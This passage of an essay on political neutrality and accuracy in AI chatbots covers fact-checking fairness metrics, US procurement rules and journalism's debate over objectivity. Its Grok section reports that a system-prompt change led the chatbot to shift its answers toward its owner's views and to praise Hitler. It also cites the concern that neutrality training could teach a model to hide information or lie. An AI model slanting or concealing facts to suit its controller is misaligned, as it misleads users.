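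Cross-party voting is a good reply to the suspicion that partisans wrote bad notes, but it doesn't account for notes that nobody wrote. If contributors overlooked misleading posts by Democrats, raters had nothing to vote on. But to close the gap, contributors would have had to write about 114,000 more notes on Democratic posts, on top of the 87,000 they did write, assuming the same success rate. Cross-party voting can also keep accurate notes off the site, as MIT Sloan points out, because partisans may refuse to endorse a correction on a contentious subject. If one party's falsehoods are more contentious than the other's, the count of helpful notes will understate that party's falsehoods.

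Neither study measured the share of each party's claims that is false, which the rule about error rates uses. But their results make it implausible that the shares are equal in every set of claims an AI might have to check, and parity conflicts with accuracy whenever the shares differ.

### Comparing verdicts after sorting by truth

One way to repair the standard is to compare how a checker treats the two parties' false claims, and separately how it treats their true ones. A checker meets this revised standard, called conditional indistinguishability, if someone who already knows whether a claim is true gets no further clue from the verdict about which party made it.

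Hardt and colleagues introduced the requirement to algorithmic fairness research as equalised odds. A prediction satisfies it if, given the true outcome, the prediction is independent of the person's group. For a lender, this means the approval rate for reliable borrowers is the same in every group, as is the rate for unreliable borrowers. Unlike statistical parity, equalised odds always permits a perfectly accurate predictor.

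Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, whichever party makes them. It checks 100 claims from each party, and 30 of party A's and 15 of party B's are false. On average, it flags 30.5 of A's claims (27 false and 3.5 true) and 17.75 of B's (13.5 false and 4.25 true). These totals make the checker look like an opponent of A, but it is equally likely to miss a false claim from either party and equally likely to wrongly flag a true one.

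Totals can also make a partisan checker look fair. Suppose a second checker supports A and catches only half of A's false claims, but otherwise behaves like the first. It will flag 18.5 claims from A and 17.75 from B. An observer who compared these totals would think the checker was fair, but one who looked only at the false claims would soon notice that it was missing many of A's.

A checker can also look more neutral by being less accurate. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on claims that PolitiFact had rated. At the chosen threshold, the model identified 92.3% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52.2% of the true or mostly true ones. The threshold affects this balance, and the test included only 201 claims on the true side. The table shows how both parties in the example would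 fare if a checker applied those rates equally to them.

| Checker | Flags from A | Flags from B | Mistakes in 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of false claims, wrongly flags 5% of true ones | 30.5 | 17.75 | 12.25 |
| The same, but catches only 50% of A's false claims | 18.5 | 17.75 | 24.25 |
| Catches 92.3% of false claims, wrongly flags 47.8% of true ones | 61.2 | 54.5 | 77.6 |

The third checker makes six times as many mistakes as the first, but the gap between its totals is only about half as large. When a checker treats both parties alike, the gap equals 15, the difference in the parties' number of false claims, multiplied by (the share of false claims it catches minus the share of true claims it wrongly flags). A checker that flagged claims by tossing a coin would have no gap. A developer who trained a chatbot to keep its totals equal would therefore be rewarding bad judgment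 as well as fairness.

Observers can judge whether each correction is fair, as well as count how many each side receives. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had an AI system write 1,614 notes for Community Notes over three months and compared them with notes that people had written on the same posts. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all marked a larger share of the AI's notes as helpful than of the human-written notes. But in one of the researchers' statistical models, the AI's advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrist raters and only about 1 point among those on the right. The result suggests that people can accept individual corrections from a source whose totals they might distrust, although a helpful rating doesn't prove that a note is accurate.

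### What equal error rates leave unequal

Supporters of B could still fairly object to the first checker in the table, because a flag against B is about twice as likely to be a mistake as a flag against A. The checker is right about 89% of the time when it flags a claim from A, but only about 76% of the time when it flags one from B. B makes fewer false claims, so mistakes make up a larger share of the flags against it.

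No adjustment can remove both complaints. Zhao and Gordon cite Alexandra Chouldechova's theorem that an imperfect checker can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags when the groups differ in how often their claims are false. Somebody has to decide which matters more. Equal error rates seem closer to impartiality, because error rates describe how the checker handles a true or a false claim, while the reliability of its flags also depends on how often each party makes false claims.

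Equal error rates do not prove impartiality in Gert's sense either. A checker that never flags anything has equal error rates, just as a chatbot that refuses every question shows no side. Unequal rates may also have a cause other than bias. If B's false claims mostly concern tax law and A's mostly concern crowd sizes, an impartial checker may miss more of B's because claims about tax law are harder to check. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that a test using only the verdicts, the groups and the truth cannot always distinguish situations that seem fair from ones that don't, because both can produce exactly the same statistics.

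### Who supplies the truth

To sort claims into true and false, a tester needs a source of truth other than the checker. Experts are the obvious choice, but they do not always agree. Wack and Warren cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers rated the same 188 posts and agreed only 59.3% of the time. In contrast, MIT Sloan reports that Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines matched expert judgment about 97.5% of the time. Agreement evidently depends a good deal on the subject.

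If the tester is biased in the same way as the checker, the test will miss the bias. Suppose both regard 10 of A's true claims as false. The checker flags them and the tester counts the flags as correct, so the checker seems to treat both parties alike. Using testers from different parties would help, but only with claims they can agree on. Those are probably the less contentious ones, and a chatbot's bias is most likely to matter on the claims they can't agree on.

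People can also mistake a proposed Community Note for a final one. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that led people to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulating a protest video. The note was wrong, but a screenshot of it spread before users had finished rating it. A tester who collected notes at that stage would have counted a false claim as true.

The repair handles a selective sample better than counting totals does. If a tester collects twice as many of party A's false claims as of party B's, the totals will change, but the share of each party's false claims that the checker catches should not, as long as the chosen claims are about as hard to judge as the rest. The tester still needs enough true claims from both parties, and PolitiFact publishes few.

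### Questions without a true answer

Sorting statements by truth also works only for claims that evidence can settle, such as "The measles vaccine is safe." Sanger's sentence, that children should be vaccinated, adds a judgment that protecting them from measles is worth a very small risk, which is easy to overlook because almost everyone shares it. Whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children depends on how someone weighs public health against the authority of parents. Two people who agree on every fact about the vaccine may disagree about that, and a tester has no grounds for marking either answer false.

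Democrats and Republicans can agree that a post is false but disagree about whether a platform should remove it. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* is about this kind of dispute, as its title indicates. Comparing a chatbot's error rates can show whether it identifies false posts equally well for both parties, but not whether it should recommend deleting them.

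Many political claims combine a fact with a judgment. Suppose a politician says a tax cut was unfair because most of the money went to the richest tenth of households. A checker can look up where the money went, but whether that was unfair depends on what people think the rich owe to everyone else. If the checker flags the whole sentence as false even though the figure is right, it can score well on a test for equal error rates only if the tester has counted one party's idea of fairness as a fact.

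## Putting accuracy first

An alternative to the unclassifiability standard puts accuracy first. Under this standard, a chatbot should say what the evidence supports, as firmly as the evidence allows, even if readers then take it for a liberal or a conservative. Anna, the economist who reported what the payroll records showed about the minimum wage, meets it.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, gives a good reason to accept that accurate answers may help one side. Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, discusses an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with chatbots made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Training a model until its conversations no longer shifted anyone's vote would penalise every change of mind,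 whatever the reason, so the model might learn to hide important information or even lie. Stray therefore doesn't treat the shift towards Biden as proof of bias. If one side has better facts and arguments, they ought to persuade people. It's unclear from the experiment whether they did, because the researchers told the models to include their own subjective thoughts.

### Truth-seeking and neutrality in one order

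The US government asks for both accuracy and neutrality in the language models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed that July, tells federal agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

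Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A company can meet the second condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

The order gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, in its pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races. A third advised against "misgendering" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Only the first is a factual error. The second model treated similar requests differently, and the third made a moral judgment, so a rule about accuracy would not have covered either.

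The two principles are compatible if read narrowly, because a model that reports an unwelcome finding is not manipulating anything. But the order's description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an official asks a model why equally qualified applicants of different races get different numbers of job interviews. If the best studies attribute part of the gap to discrimination by employers, the truth-seeking principle requires the model to report this. Another official, who regards systemic racism as a dogma, could object that the answer violates the neutrality principle. The exception for judgments the user requested may not apply, since the first official asked only for an explanation. The order does not specify which principle prevails.

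The implementing guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) doesn't either. A footnote in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) says truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, but the two principles would hardly ever conflict in that case.

The guidance mainly concerns paperwork. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and obtain documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model was developed and tested. They may also ask for the vendor's own results on bias and accuracy. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

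### What went into the contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, had to turn the principles into contract terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order. It prohibited contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments but left out the order's exception for judgments that users request or can see. Taken literally, it might have stopped a contractor from setting up a model to write one-sided practice material for a debate.

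A second draft in June still referred to the principles, and technology companies objected. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the version that became mandatory on 19 October 2026 largely abandons the principles. It drops the ban on partisan judgments and comes close to an accuracy-first standard by requiring contractors to make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.

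However, the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The clause no longer lists the principles, but it lets the government ask contractors how they test for compliance with them. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), the procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman sees the revisions as a sign of how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could call a view ideological and then refuse to work with the company whose model expressed it.

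The Pentagon kept both principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract language for buyers to adapt. A company selling the same model to the Pentagon and a civilian agency could therefore have to promise neutrality only in its Pentagon contract.

### Grok and political violence

Elon Musk's company xAI also claims both aims. It describes its chatbot Grok as committed to "political neutrality" and "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. In the summer of 2025, Grok gave an answer about political violence that Musk disliked.

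On 13 June a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House of Representatives, and her husband, and wounded a state senator and his wife. While the killer's motives were still emerging, Musk cited the attack as proof that the far left is "murderously violent" (Fast Company, *Inside Elon Musk’s Grok*, 2025), but Grok rejected the claim.

A few days later, a user of X asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk continues to rage at his chatbot for citing facts* quotes most of the reply. Grok said the data suggested that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", citing the Capitol riot of January 2021 and mass shootings such as the 2019 one in El Paso. It described left-wing violence as rising, especially during the 2020 protests, but less lethal and often aimed at property. It added that reporting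 could be biased and that definitions of violence varied.

Musk called this "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. When another user then asked whether it agreed with him, Grok replied that it did not fully agree and that its analysis relied on data from academics and think tanks, according to Xataka On's *'Major Fail': Elon Musk Says He’s Fixing Grok*.

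On 21 June, Musk asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training Grok. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found many false claims among the replies, including one that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In the published prompt, xAI added that such claims should be well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI temporarily took it offline.

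The New York Times tested the effect of these changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the prompts xAI had used on different dates. The questions were written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. When asked which side had been more violent, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the May prompt. Under the prompt of 6 July, it answered that data and analysis associated the left with more violent incidents.

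By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues, according to the Times report quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A business version without these prompts gave more neutral answers, so the prompts probably caused much of the slant.

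The Decoder's account mentions Musk's complaint and the new prompts, but no new evidence about political violence. If the evidence was the same in July as in June, something other than evidence changed the answer, which breaks the accuracy-first standard even if the new answer was right. Musk could reply that he thought the June answer was false and that a company committed to truth should correct its errors. Whether that defence works depends on what the evidence showed.

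### Which side has been more violent

Death counts support Grok's June answer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in September 2025 that right-wing attacks had killed 112 people in the United States in the previous decade and left-wing attacks had killed 13. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) adds that right-wing violence has been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since at least 2001.

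An earlier count by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covered September 2001 to the end of 2016. It attributed 62 of 85 fatal extremist attacks to the far right and the other 23 to radical Islamists, who killed slightly more people in total. A question that offers only left and right as answers leaves out the Islamist attacks.

It is harder to say which side has been violent more often. The think tank counted more right-wing than left-wing attacks and plots over the decade, but more left-wing ones in the first half of 2025, when the numbers were very small. The answer depends heavily on what counts as an incident. A researcher could include foiled plots or arson during protests, and could record a night of rioting as one incident or as fifty. Researchers also have to decide whose violence is political. The Anti-Defamation League's annual figures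 for killings by extremists include some with no apparent ideological motive, such as murders by white supremacist gang members in nonpolitical disputes.

A count of deaths therefore shows much more violence from the right, while a count of every fire and broken window in 2020 might show more from the left. Grok's July answer may be defensible by the second count, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know which side had killed more people.

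The June answer had flaws too. Grok said that both of its examples had caused "significant fatalities", although nearly all the deaths were in El Paso, where the gunman killed 23 people. It was also more confident about frequency than the varying definitions allow. But the answer's main conclusion was sound, and Musk was wrong to call it objectively false. An observer would probably have guessed from the answer that Grok was on the left.

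### When accuracy suits the right

Accuracy can also suit conservatives, who complained most loudly about the inaccurate historical pictures mentioned in the executive order. Brookings identifies the model as Google's Gemini, which had also produced inaccurate images of Nazis and nineteenth-century senators. It may have been overcorrecting for racial bias.

People saw politics in the inaccurate pictures, but few would guess an artist's party from an ordinary portrait of George Washington, so this case is not quite the reverse of the Grok case. Rent control is a closer parallel. Most economists think it reduces the supply or quality of rented housing. A chatbot that said so in a city where only the left campaigns for rent control would probably sound conservative, even if it reported findings that the left likes just as readily.

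### Training for truth

If accurate answers favour one side more often than the other, training a model to be truthful might give it an apparent leaning. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this on reward models, which score another model's answers during training. They used everyday and scientific facts to train reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, then had the models score pairs of political statements on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning.

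The reward models tended to score the left-leaning statements higher. The preference was strongest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and larger ones leaned further.

One explanation is that the left-leaning statements were more often true. That is plausible for climate change but less so for unions, where many disagreements are about values. The training data contained little that was openly political, so the reward models may have learned something other than truth, such as a preference for statements that sound like a textbook, which would favour whichever side wrote in that style. The study did not establish which explanation was right, and its models were very small by today's standards.

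Grok's later record is at least consistent with the finding. Musk promised that Grok 4, released in July 2025, would be "maximally truth-seeking", but in the late-summer run of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey, Americans saw Grok as the most left-slanted model. This is weak evidence, because nobody outside xAI knows how much of Grok's training rewarded accuracy.

### What accuracy cannot settle

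Some questions have no accurate answer. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". According to Brookings, Musk called this idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Evidence can show how many people believe false stories, or how fast a population will shrink, but deciding which is the bigger threat also requires a judgement about what is most worth protecting about Western civilisation.

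Fortune (2025) reports a similar answer, in which Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Like the claim that a tax cut was unfair, that statement combines facts with a judgment.

An accuracy-first chatbot can answer such questions by explaining what each answer assumes. It could say that falling fertility matters most to people who fear an ageing workforce or the loss of a culture, and that false information matters most to people who fear for elections. Readers can check the facts in that reply, but the chatbot can't use accuracy to decide whose fears to mention.

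Accuracy also does not determine which facts belong in an answer. Stray points out that there are many ways to deceive people using only true facts, and regards persuasion as manipulative if it leaves out key information or perspectives. The chatbot that summarised the senator's record on veterans made such an omission. Grok's June answer mentioned a mass shooting by a right-wing gunman but not the 2017 attack in which a left-wing gunman shot at Republican members of Congress during baseball practice. Only the gunman died in that attack, so mentioning it would not have changed the conclusion about deaths. But a Republican who remembered it might reasonably have trusted the answer less.

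Word choice raises the same problem. Grok described the events of January 2021 as a "riot" and those of 2020 as "protests". Both words are accurate, because a mob stormed the Capitol and most of the 2020 demonstrations were peaceful. But there were also riots in 2020, and many people in Washington that January only protested, so a conservative could object to the pair of words without disputing any facts.

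### Completeness and calibration

Defenders of accuracy can reply that a misleading answer is not really accurate, and widen the standard to include completeness and calibration. A complete answer contains every fact that would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. Requiring completeness addresses the senator's missing votes, and Grok's July answer if it left out the number of deaths.

A speaker is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely turn out to be true. Testing calibration would catch a chatbot that presented a disputed count of violent incidents as settled. But the test can miss partiality if the tester looks only at the overall figure. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 claims by party A and 100 by party B a probability of 80% each, and 70 of A's claims and 90 of B's turn out to be true. Overall, exactly 80% of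 the claims are true (160 of 200), so the chatbot appears perfectly calibrated even though it overrated A's claims and underrated B's.

A tester can fix this by checking each party's claims separately. If a chatbot is well calibrated for both parties, it isn't systematically giving either one's claims too much credit, at least among the claims tested. But a chatbot can be well calibrated without looking at any evidence. If 80% of each party's claims are true, it can pass by answering "80%" every time, so the tester also has to check how well it separates true claims from false ones. None of this works for claims that nobody ever verifies.

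Completeness is harder to define, because which facts would change a reader's conclusion depends on what the reader cares about. When deciding whether to support a carbon tax, someone worried about climate change needs to know how far it would cut emissions, while someone worried about poor households needs to know who would pay. An answer that included every fact that might matter to anyone would be too long to read, and the order of the facts would still favour some concerns over others.

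A chatbot could ask users what they care about and choose facts accordingly. It would give different people different answers, but openly and at their request, unlike ChatGPT with memory in the Princeton audit. But many people will not want to answer questions about their values before they get a reply, and some will not know which facts they are missing.

Alternatively, it could include the facts each side considers most important. No one can identify those from the evidence alone, so someone would have to ask people on each side, as Stray proposes to do with maximum equal approval.

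## What journalism's dispute over objectivity shows

Journalists have argued for a century about how to choose fairly among accurate facts. Some want reporters to hide their opinions so that readers cannot tell where they stand. Others want reporters to follow a method that stops their opinions from deciding what they report, even if readers can guess those opinions. Both camps have called their aim objectivity, which has probably prolonged the dispute. The unclassifiability standard tests only how well a speaker hides their opinions.

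### Lippmann's case for a method

In 1920 the American journalists Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz published *A Test of the News*, a study of how the New York Times had covered the Russian Revolution. According to Lowery (2023), whose essay has the same title, they found that the newspaper had reported events that never happened and had reported at least 91 times that the Bolshevik regime was close to collapse. They blamed the hopes of its reporters and editors, who wanted the Bolsheviks to lose and so believed the American officials and supporters of the old regime who supplied the news.

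Deleting opinions from these reports would not have corrected them. A sentence such as "Officials expect the regime to fall within weeks" expresses no view about Bolshevism, but it still misleads readers if the officials are wrong.

Lippmann assumed that journalists would always have biases. He wanted them to work more like scientists, taking time over a story and checking whether officials had told them the truth. Sulzberger (2023), in *Journalism's Essential Value*, adds that Lippmann wanted them to look for evidence against their own hypotheses. According to Streckfuss (1990), the people who promoted objectivity in the 1920s realised that humans could not be objective, and proposed a scientific method to compensate. Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel revived this reading in *The Elements of Journalism*. They explain that originally "the method is objective, not the journalist", a line quoted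 in Nieman Reports' *An Argument Why Journalists Should Not Abandon Objectivity*.

On this view, a reporter's politics no more discredit a story than a chemist's hopes discredit an experiment. Lippmann and Merz could check the Times's reporting against what later happened in Russia without knowing how anyone at the paper voted.

Lippmann did not always follow the method he recommended. Lowery points out that during the Second World War, Lippmann used his newspaper column to spread racist misinformation about Japanese Americans.

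### Quotation marks as protection

In her 1972 article *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual*, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman examined what reporters did when they wanted a story to count as objective. They worked to tight deadlines and worried about libel suits and reprimands from their superiors, so they protected themselves with routines that anyone could see on the page. They put contested claims in quotation marks, paired each claim with a rival one, added supporting facts and placed the most important information first.

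In one of her examples, a senator claims that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in developing a type of missile. The reporter cannot check this before the deadline, but can truthfully write that the senator said it, and can call the defence secretary for a denial. The story then contains two accurate statements about who said what, but readers still do not know which country is ahead. If anyone complains, the reporter can point to the quotations.

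Tuchman called such routines a ritual because they protect the reporter whether or not they bring the story closer to the truth. A reporter can also use them to disguise an opinion by finding and quoting somebody else who will express it. The routines apply only to the form of a story. When the reporters she studied had to defend their choice of what to cover, they could appeal only to their own news judgment.

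The routines have some value. The defence secretary may have figures that prove the senator wrong, and a person accused of something deserves a chance to reply. But an empty denial protects the reporter as much as a useful one does.

A chatbot that writes "supporters argue", "critics contend" and "the issue is complex" uses routines similar to those of journalists, and its developer has similar reasons to want protection. Four companies have received demand letters from a state attorney general over their chatbots' rankings of presidents. A company in that position can defend an answer that quotes both sides more easily than one that reaches a conclusion. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to be neutral, the answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", and readers saw less slant in them. Some of this improvement could have come from better arguments for the neglected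 side, and some from the reassuring words.

An evaluator could separate these effects by deleting the stock phrases and asking new readers to rate what remained. If those readers found the answers slanted, even though every argument was still there, the phrases had created much of the earlier appearance of impartiality.

An evaluator can also ask a chatbot questions that evidence can settle to different degrees, such as whether the measles vaccine is safe, whether a minimum wage reduces employment and whether a tax on inheritance is fair. If it replies to all three that people disagree and both sides have a point, it is performing a ritual. A chatbot with a method would answer the vaccine question directly, explain what different studies of the minimum wage found, and set out competing values only for the tax.

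### False balance in climate coverage

Reporters who pair claims regardless of the evidence create false balance, presenting positions as equally supported when they are not. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) looked for it in four leading American newspapers: the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. They randomly sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories about global warming that the papers published between 1988 and 2002. In that sample, 340 stories dealt with whether human activity was contributing to the warming.

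In 53% of the 340 stories, the reporter gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations could explain everything. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and about 6% emphasised doubts about it. The share of balanced stories was significantly out of line with the scientific consensus every year from 1990 onwards.

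Boykoff and Boykoff blamed the professional norm of balance and did not accuse the reporters of favouring a party. Reporters often use balance as a substitute for checking a claim when they lack the time or expertise to check it. Readers of a balanced story would have had trouble guessing which side its reporter was on, so the story would have met the unclassifiability standard while misinforming them. The reporter may even have been impartial in Gert's sense, like a judge who decides cases by coin toss out of laziness, but the story still benefited people who wanted to delay action on emissions.

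Boykoff and Boykoff also examined coverage of what to do about warming and, ScienceBlog reports, classed 78% of it as balanced. They counted this as bias too, on the grounds that scientists generally agreed that immediate and mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts their finding about the causes of warming but objects that here they confuse what the science shows with what governments ought to do. The objection is a good one, because whether to make emission cuts compulsory depends partly on who should bear the cost, and a reporter who gives both sides of that question equal space may be treating them fairly. The 78% is therefore much weaker evidence of false balance than the 53% they found in coverage of the causes.

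The 2004 study's figures don't describe recent newspapers either. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) examined 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90% represented the human role in climate change accurately. Another 150, or under 6%, gave false balance, and 113 denied the human role or played it down. The comparison with 2004 is loose, because the newer sample included letters and editorials and only two of the original four papers. Several conservative papers, including Britain's Daily Mail, were significantly less accurate than the rest. McAllister and colleagues complain that researchers still cite the 2004 study as evidence of a current problem.

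One study found that press releases opposing action on climate change received about twice as much coverage in three American newspapers as those calling for it. Such coverage could favour one side even if every article were accurate.

### Whose neutrality

Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, criticizes how reporters ask for trust. In a 2010 essay he called their usual stance "the view from nowhere", a phrase he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The reporter takes a position midway between two parties and presents the lack of a viewpoint as a reason to be believed. Rosen objects to treating this position as a sign that the reporter has verified the facts, because anyone can take it without checking anything. He has no objection to verification itself, but would prefer reporters to tell readers what their viewpoint is.

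Wesley Lowery, a Black reporter who had worked for the Washington Post, argued in the New York Times in 2020 that mostly white editors had decided what counted as neutral, based on what would not offend white readers. His 2023 essay gives the example of "officer-involved shooting", which newspapers use when the police shoot someone. The phrase sounds neutral but omits who fired. Lowery thinks too many news organisations cared as much about projecting impartiality as about achieving it.

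His criticism applies to how an evaluator chooses observers. A panel of readers who all find "officer-involved shooting" unremarkable will report no slant in a chatbot that uses the phrase. Other readers might recognise at once whose point of view it reflects. Adding them to the panel would expose the problem, but someone would still have to decide whether their reading was right.

Lowery wants reporters to be rigorous, to hear every interested party in good faith and to be open about possible conflicts of interest. He wants newsrooms to employ people with different backgrounds and political inclinations, because each will notice things that the others miss. He thinks editors should judge a journalist's impartiality only by the published work.

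The Associated Press took the opposite view in May 2021, when it fired Emily Wilder, a 22-year-old new hire, after she posted on Twitter about fighting between Israel and Hamas. *The War on Objectivity in American Journalism* (Liberties, 2023), the historian David Greenberg's defense of objectivity, notes that her job did not involve covering the Middle East. The agency forbids staff to voice political opinions in public because that could damage its reputation and endanger its reporters. Those are serious reasons, but they concern what people think of the agency and would apply even if Wilder's reporting were flawless.

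Other critics would give up the word "objectivity." For *Beyond Objectivity* (2023), Leonard Downie, a former editor of the Washington Post, and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News, interviewed more than 75 news leaders and other journalists. They propose replacing objectivity with standards for fair and accurate reporting that younger journalists will find more relevant. CommonWealth Beacon quotes two of the editors they interviewed, one of whom said that objectivity was not even possible, and the other that the younger journalists in his newsroom wanted it gone.

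Downie himself is more cautious. In a newspaper essay summarised by the First Amendment Coalition, he reports that other journalists believe pursuing objectivity can produce false balance, but he still wants reporters to be nonpartisan and avoid expressing opinions on controversial issues. As an editor, he went further and stopped voting to keep his mind open.

### The defence of objectivity

Martin Baron, who edited the Boston Globe and then the Washington Post, told an audience at Harvard that critics of objectivity wrongly equate it with neutrality, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Warning for journalists* (2024).

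Baron's best example comes from the day before he took over at the Globe. The paper ran a column about a Catholic priest accused of abusing as many as 80 children. The columnist gave the accusers' claim that the Church had known and kept moving the priest between parishes, then gave the Church's denial, and ended by saying that the truth might never come out because the documents were under court seal. Baron describes this as balance in the NYU Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Marty Baron Shares Insights on His Career, The State of Journalism* (2023). At his first news meeting, he asked whether the paper could find out who was telling the truth. The paper's investigation exposed the Church's cover-up of sexual abuse by clergy.

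Readers of the finished investigation could easily tell whom the Globe believed, but that does not make the investigation partial. The reporters had an open question and looked for evidence, and they would presumably have had to report it if the documents had supported the Church.

Baron (2024), in *The Case for Objective, Investigative, and Local Journalism*, points out that journalists themselves expect objectivity from judges, doctors and banks that decide on loans. A doctor may have hunches, but patients expect the doctor to let test results overrule them. A doctor who finds a tumour does not give equal time to the possibility that the patient is healthy.

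A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, prefers the word "independence" to "objectivity". He wants reporters to state facts plainly even if they seem to favour one side, and not to quote a fringe position just to avoid accusations of bias. He also wants them to treat serious political disputes as open. For example, a reporter should write that the climate is warming, then examine the arguments about what to do as if the answer were not yet known.

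He describes a case where following the evidence helped someone the paper had often criticised. In 2019 a convoy carrying aid to Venezuela caught fire at the border, and foreign leaders blamed President Nicolás Maduro's forces. Times reporters examined video footage and found that an opponent of the government had most likely started the fire by accident with a petrol bomb. A regular reader would probably have guessed that the paper disapproved of Maduro, but that would have been little help in predicting this story. Reports that go against a known sympathy are better evidence of impartiality than a tone that reveals no sympathy.

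Sulzberger admits that the method can fail. Most journalists at large papers are college graduates who live in big cities, and their assumptions affect what they regard as settled. He writes that during the pandemic the press was too quick to dismiss the theory that the virus had leaked from a laboratory and asked too few questions about long school closures. Reporters who follow the experts will repeat the experts' mistakes, and a chatbot trained to defer to experts has the same weakness.

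Baron and Lowery agree about more than the tone of their exchanges suggests. Lowery insists that nobody is attacking verification and that his complaint is about editors who fail to meet their own standard. The New Republic's *The Blind Spots in Marty Baron's Case for Objectivity* also finds Baron's defence of the practice flawed. Their real disagreement is about whether reporters should hide their opinions. Baron thinks it is unhelpful for reporters to post whatever they like on social media, because a newspaper's reputation depends on work that editors have checked together.

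Reporters have a strong practical reason to hide their opinions. Partisans already tend to see hostile bias in even-handed coverage, and knowing how a reporter votes would give them another reason to dismiss accurate work. But this reason concerns whether people believe the reporter, and Anthropic's trait could likewise help people of both parties trust Claude without making Claude any more impartial. Hiding opinions can also do harm if a writer who is afraid of seeming to take a side chooses a vague phrase over a clear one.

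### Due impartiality in Britain

British broadcasters have a legal duty of "due impartiality", which does not require false balance. Guidance from the communications regulator, Ofcom (2025), defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters therefore do not have to divide time equally or represent every argument.

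In *Section 2* of its editorial guidelines, on impartiality, the BBC adds that audiences should know that no personal or other agenda is influencing what it broadcasts or how it covers a story. This is close to Gert's definition because it concerns what influences the speaker.

Under an older edition of the BBC guidelines, programme-makers should give views "due weight", and minority views need not receive the same weight as the prevailing consensus. A programme about how measles spreads does not need an opponent of vaccination to answer each doctor, because the evidence supports the doctors, but a debate about making vaccination compulsory needs people on both sides. The BBC's impartiality also incorporates the principles of a democratic society, which a strictly neutral speaker could not accept, so its presenters do not have to be neutral between holding elections and abolishing them.

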